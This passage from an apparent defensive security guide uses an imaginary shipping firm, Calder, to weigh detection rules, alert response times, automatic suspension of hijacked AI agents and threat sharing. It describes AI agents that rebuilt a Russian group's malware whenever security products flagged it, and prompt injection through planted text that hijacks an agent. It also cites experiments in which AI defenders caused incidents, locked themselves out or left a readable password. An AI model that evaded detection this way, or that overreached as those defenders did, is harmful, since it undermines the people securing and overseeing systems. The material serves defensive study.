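| Keywords and text patterns, final version | A live log-search system | 15 of 50 |

Maiorano attributes the last drop to a workaround needed to make the rules compatible with the live system, not to the attacks. On the live system, the rules also caught only 7 of 50 prompts from a second collection and wrongly flagged 7.7% of harmless text. At that rate, Calder would get about 3,080 false alerts a month from its 40,000 sessions.

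Both collections consist of harmful requests rather than instructions planted for someone else's agent to read, so the catch rates may not apply to prompt injection. Defenders should test a rule in the system that will run it.

A high catch rate can also be meaningless if a tool raises too many false alarms. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested tools that watch for changes to an agent's stored memory and settings. The broadest tools caught most or all of the attacks, but one of them, STIDE, also flagged 26 of 28 clean runs. Agents constantly change their own files, so a fair test needs to include plenty of harmless agent activity.

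### Rules written by AI

Language models can draft detection rules from threat reports. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and settings on this task. Each received a description of the behaviour to detect, access to 37 public reports, and logs from staged attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.637 out of 1. The average across all models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines but only 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, partly because every cloud attack had several steps. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably score higher.

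Intermediate work, such as finding the right report, makes up 35% of the score, so the score doesn't show what share of attacks the rules would catch. The other 65% measures the quality of the finished rule, and the best model earned 57% of the points available for that part.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested five models without the tools for reading threat reports. Total scores fell by 0.08 to 0.15. The researchers concluded that the reports were essential, but much of the drop was automatic, since a model without reports can't earn points for reading them. The quality of the finished rules fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the task description already specified what to look for and the reports had little to add. A team that has only a report would depend on it much more.

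AutoSigma, built by Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, has one model write a rule and another critique it until the result looks right. The second model may detect a missing field, but someone still has to stage the attack to find out whether the rule works.

The same team's *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) deals with attackers who switch techniques. Its system, ARMS, takes an existing rule, looks for related techniques and writes new rules for those that apply to the company's systems. About 92% of the new rules detected the original behaviour. But some of the related techniques are poor substitutes. In one example, ARMS goes from listing accounts to listing running programs, which would give an intruder few account names. ARMS works from a description of the company's systems rather than its live logs, so Calder would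 have to measure the false alarms itself.

Other systems look for attacks that existing rules have missed. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that re-examines security incidents at Microsoft's customers. Over 120 days, it added new alerts to about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Based on customer feedback, its precision (the share of its alerts that were correct) was 80.1%, but this doesn't measure how many attacks it missed. On *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026), which tests open-ended searches for signs of an attack, the leading model in April passed the test for only five of 13 tactics.

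### Detection times in simulated attacks

Researchers who build attacking agents often don't test whether a defender would notice them. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) leaves that question to future work, although its agents left traces that standard security tools record.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) measured detection in 20 experiments, each with an attacker running Claude Opus 4.6 and an AI defender that had 30 minutes to prepare. Detection took from eight minutes to more than two hours, and in three experiments the defender never noticed the attacker. Defenders most often detected attackers through network scans and failed logins. The attackers used none of the usual methods of hiding, such as encrypting their communications, so a more careful intruder could remain undetected for longer.

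All ten attacks on a simulated company network succeeded, while the ten on a military-style network failed or stalled. The researchers attribute the difference to the layout of the military network, which isolated its sections from one another. But the company network also had default passwords on important systems, and two networks are too few to separate the effect of layout from that of passwords.

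In eight of the ten successful attacks, the intruders took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for managing computers, and used it to send commands. Calder's tests should include an intruder who controls a security tool, because software that trusts the tool may ignore the tool's actions.

### GTG-20006 and the value of signatures

Spies have traditionally paid people to replace malware once security companies learned to recognise it. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, left much of this work to AI agents, which rebuilt its malware whenever a security product flagged it. According to Anthropic, the group then put each new version on a disposable server for use against victims. Some of the malware also blocked security updates on the victim's machine, so a new signature might never reach it.

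How long a signature stays useful depends largely on how fast the attacker can rebuild the malware. Suppose a security company always needs 24 hours to recognise a new version, and the attacker starts rebuilding as soon as that version is recognised. If rebuilding takes a week, signatures work for seven days out of every eight, or 88% of the time. If it takes an hour, they work for one hour in 25, or 4%. Old signatures still help a company find machines infected with earlier versions, but they are much less useful for stopping the next attack.

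Many intrusions involve no malicious file for a signature to match. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware.

GTG-20006 changed its malware, but it still had to get into accounts, keep its access and take the data out. Besides registering devices and exporting mailboxes, it tricked people into approving sign-ins and ran scheduled jobs to renew stolen tokens. Rules on credential use, persistence and outgoing data can catch these steps whatever the malware looks like. Such rules are also harder for attackers to practise against when a company writes them for its own systems, because information like Calder's list of which machines may use which login isn't for sale the way a security product is.

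The case does not prove that behavioural rules would have stopped the group, because Anthropic reports no test of them and doesn't say whether the security products recognised the malware's files or its behaviour. Anthropic gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded, and says only that attackers can now outpace defenders "at least in theory". The group may have kept registering devices because few victims were watching for new registrations. If an attacker could see when a behavioural rule fired, agents could adapt to that rule in much the same way.

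### The response budget

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their first move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the intruder began exfiltrating data within four minutes of entry. CrowdStrike says breakout was 65% faster on average than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. These figures cover criminal intrusions in general, and agent-driven intrusions may be faster.

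Suppose an alert at Calder waits 20 minutes for an analyst to assess it, and containing the intruder takes another 15. The total of 35 minutes is longer than the average breakout. Alternatively, a program could suspend the credential involved within a minute. To compare the two, assume that breakout times average 29 minutes and that an intruder who hasn't yet moved is equally likely to do so in any minute. The share who have moved on after *t* minutes is then

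1 − e^(−*t*/29)

| Calder's response | Intruders who move on first, if the alert comes at entry | If it comes 10 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes to assess, 15 to contain | 70% | 79% |
| 10 minutes to assess, 15 to contain | 58% | 70% |
| Automatic suspension within a minute | 3% | 32% |

Halving the time to assess an alert helps only a little. With automatic suspension, most of the remaining risk comes from late detection, so Calder should work on earlier alerts next. Even then, an intruder as fast as the fastest on record would be gone before the program acted. Suspending one credential also wouldn't stop an intruder who has a webshell or a second stolen password.

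Including supporting evidence in an alert can make it quicker to assess. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a program that looks for unapproved agents on company computers and attaches the evidence to every finding, so analysts can see why it reported a tool.

The imaginary theft from Calder's shipment server shows why early alerts matter. The support agent leaked the password at 10:03, and the intruder logged in with it at 10:41. Analysts working at their usual pace would have finished at 10:38, three minutes before the login, if the leak had triggered an alert, but not until 11:16 if the login had been the first alert. By then the intruder had reached the backup server and sent out 2 GB of data.

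Preparation also gives defenders more time. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an earlier study from the *Synthetic APTs* team, an AI defender tripled the time the attacker needed, to just over 12 hours, by proactively replacing passwords. On another network, a defender detected the attack in 32 minutes and contained it in 48, which would be too slow to stop an average criminal intrusion.

### The cost of suspending the wrong agent

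Calder's sequence rule produces 24 alerts a month, of which four are real and 20 are false. If every alert suspends the support agent, false alerts will interrupt customer service 20 times a month. If each of these interruptions costs $400 in staff time and delayed shipments, they cost Calder $8,000 a month. Automatic suspension then saves money if the four correct suspensions prevent more than $2,000 of damage each, on average.

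The same response would be a bad idea for Calder's single-call rule, which produces 2,000 false alerts for every 18 real ones. Each correct suspension would have to prevent more than $44,000 of damage to justify the false ones, and the agent would be out of service for much of the month.

Calder can reduce the cost of a mistake by having the program stop only one session while the agent continues to serve everyone else. Each session needs its own short-lived credential for this, because sessions that share one database login can only be stopped together. Stopping one session by mistake costs perhaps $10, which lowers the break-even point from $2,000 to $50.

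An AI system could also check each alert before the suspension. The agent tested in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed 14 of 475 real incidents and mistook 85 of 319 false alarms for real ones. At those rates, the check would cut Calder's 20 mistaken suspensions to about five and still catch nearly all the real attacks. But it would use up some of the time saved.

Automatic responses can also cause damage. In Balassone and colleagues' experiments, one defender caused five incidents by tightening security too aggressively, and another locked itself out. A third left a readable password on the machines it was trying to protect, and the attacker found it. An outsider could also trigger a suspension rule on purpose to take Calder's agent offline. Calder should limit what the program can suspend, make every suspension easy to reverse, and test the response as thoroughly as the rule that triggers it.

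### When the agent is the route in

If an attacker has hijacked the agent, the team should act in this order:

1. Stop its credentials. Suspend the agent's logins, tokens and keys, including any it shares with other programs, and cancel its scheduled jobs. Pause the agent but don't delete or restart it, because a restart may erase its current prompt.
2. Preserve its context and memory. Copy the full prompt, the tool-call log, the stored memories, the tool descriptions and the version numbers of the model and scaffold. Don't ask the agent to explain itself, because the hostile text is still in its prompt and may shape the answer.
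3. Trace what it read. Work backwards from the first harmful action to the email, page or memory that preceded it. Then search for other sessions and agents that read the same text.
4. Replace everything it could have revealed. Assume that the attacker has every password and key the agent could read, and look for new accounts or keys that the attacker may have created to survive the change.
5. Restore and retest. Use a copy of the agent's memory from before it read the hostile text, and send that text to the restored agent in isolation before returning it to service.

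The team suspends the credentials first because this takes seconds and destroys no evidence. The third step usually takes longest. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, the operating system's records showed that the agent had changed its own files in all 21 attacks, but they showed the same in all 21 matching harmless runs. Those records can't connect a false memory to an email that arrived over the network, so the team needs the agent's own log.

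Backups need checking too. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who ran a campaign using stolen AI keys, tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

### Sharing what the team finds

Planted text that works on Calder's agent may also work on other shipping companies' agents. Calder can warn them through its industry's Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), which circulates threat reports among companies in the same sector. A good report would describe the sequence of actions, the permissions the attack needed, and a tested detection rule, including the attacks it caught and the false alarms it raised. Calder could send the report in the STIX format so that other companies' software can read it.

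Sharing threat data by sector makes sense when attackers specialise, but one group of agents can attack several industries at once. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that smaller companies often struggle to use shared data because it arrives in large volumes with little analysis or context.

Calder should also tell the model developer. If an attacker stole one of Calder's AI keys, the developer may be able to see what the thief did with it. If the attacker used the developer's model, the times and commands in Calder's logs could help the developer find the attacker's account. Outside tips can lead to action. Anthropic removed a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from investigators at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner.

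Developers share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but cloud companies can't join unless they build or deploy frontier models themselves. To fill this gap, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. Model developers, cloud companies and other providers from around the world would pool signs of hostile agents, warn organisations outside the exchange and eventually coordinate action against attackers. The pooled information could expose an attack split among several models.

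The proposal follows the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to combat fraud. The exchange grew from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shared were new to the organisations receiving them. Its success shows that competitors will cooperate on some threats, but a record of an agent's session can be much more sensitive than a report of a scam website.

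An agent's session may contain customers' messages, employees' names and confidential business data. European privacy law may restrict sharing it, and competition law can make rival companies wary of exchanging information. The future of the main US law on sharing cyber threat information was also uncertain when the researchers wrote in May 2026. They suggest using methods that let organisations analyse data jointly without handing it over, and legally protecting those that share in good faith.

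Companies also have commercial reasons not to report attacks. Reporting takes staff time, may reveal trade secrets and can damage a company's reputation, while much of the benefit goes to others. Members of a small, trusted group may share more openly, but they see fewer attacks. Public warnings reach everyone, including attackers, whose agents can read them and adapt.

Calder can avoid many of these problems by sharing the rule and the sequence of actions while keeping customers' messages and full session logs to itself. Other companies can then test the rule on their own logs and report how often it fires.
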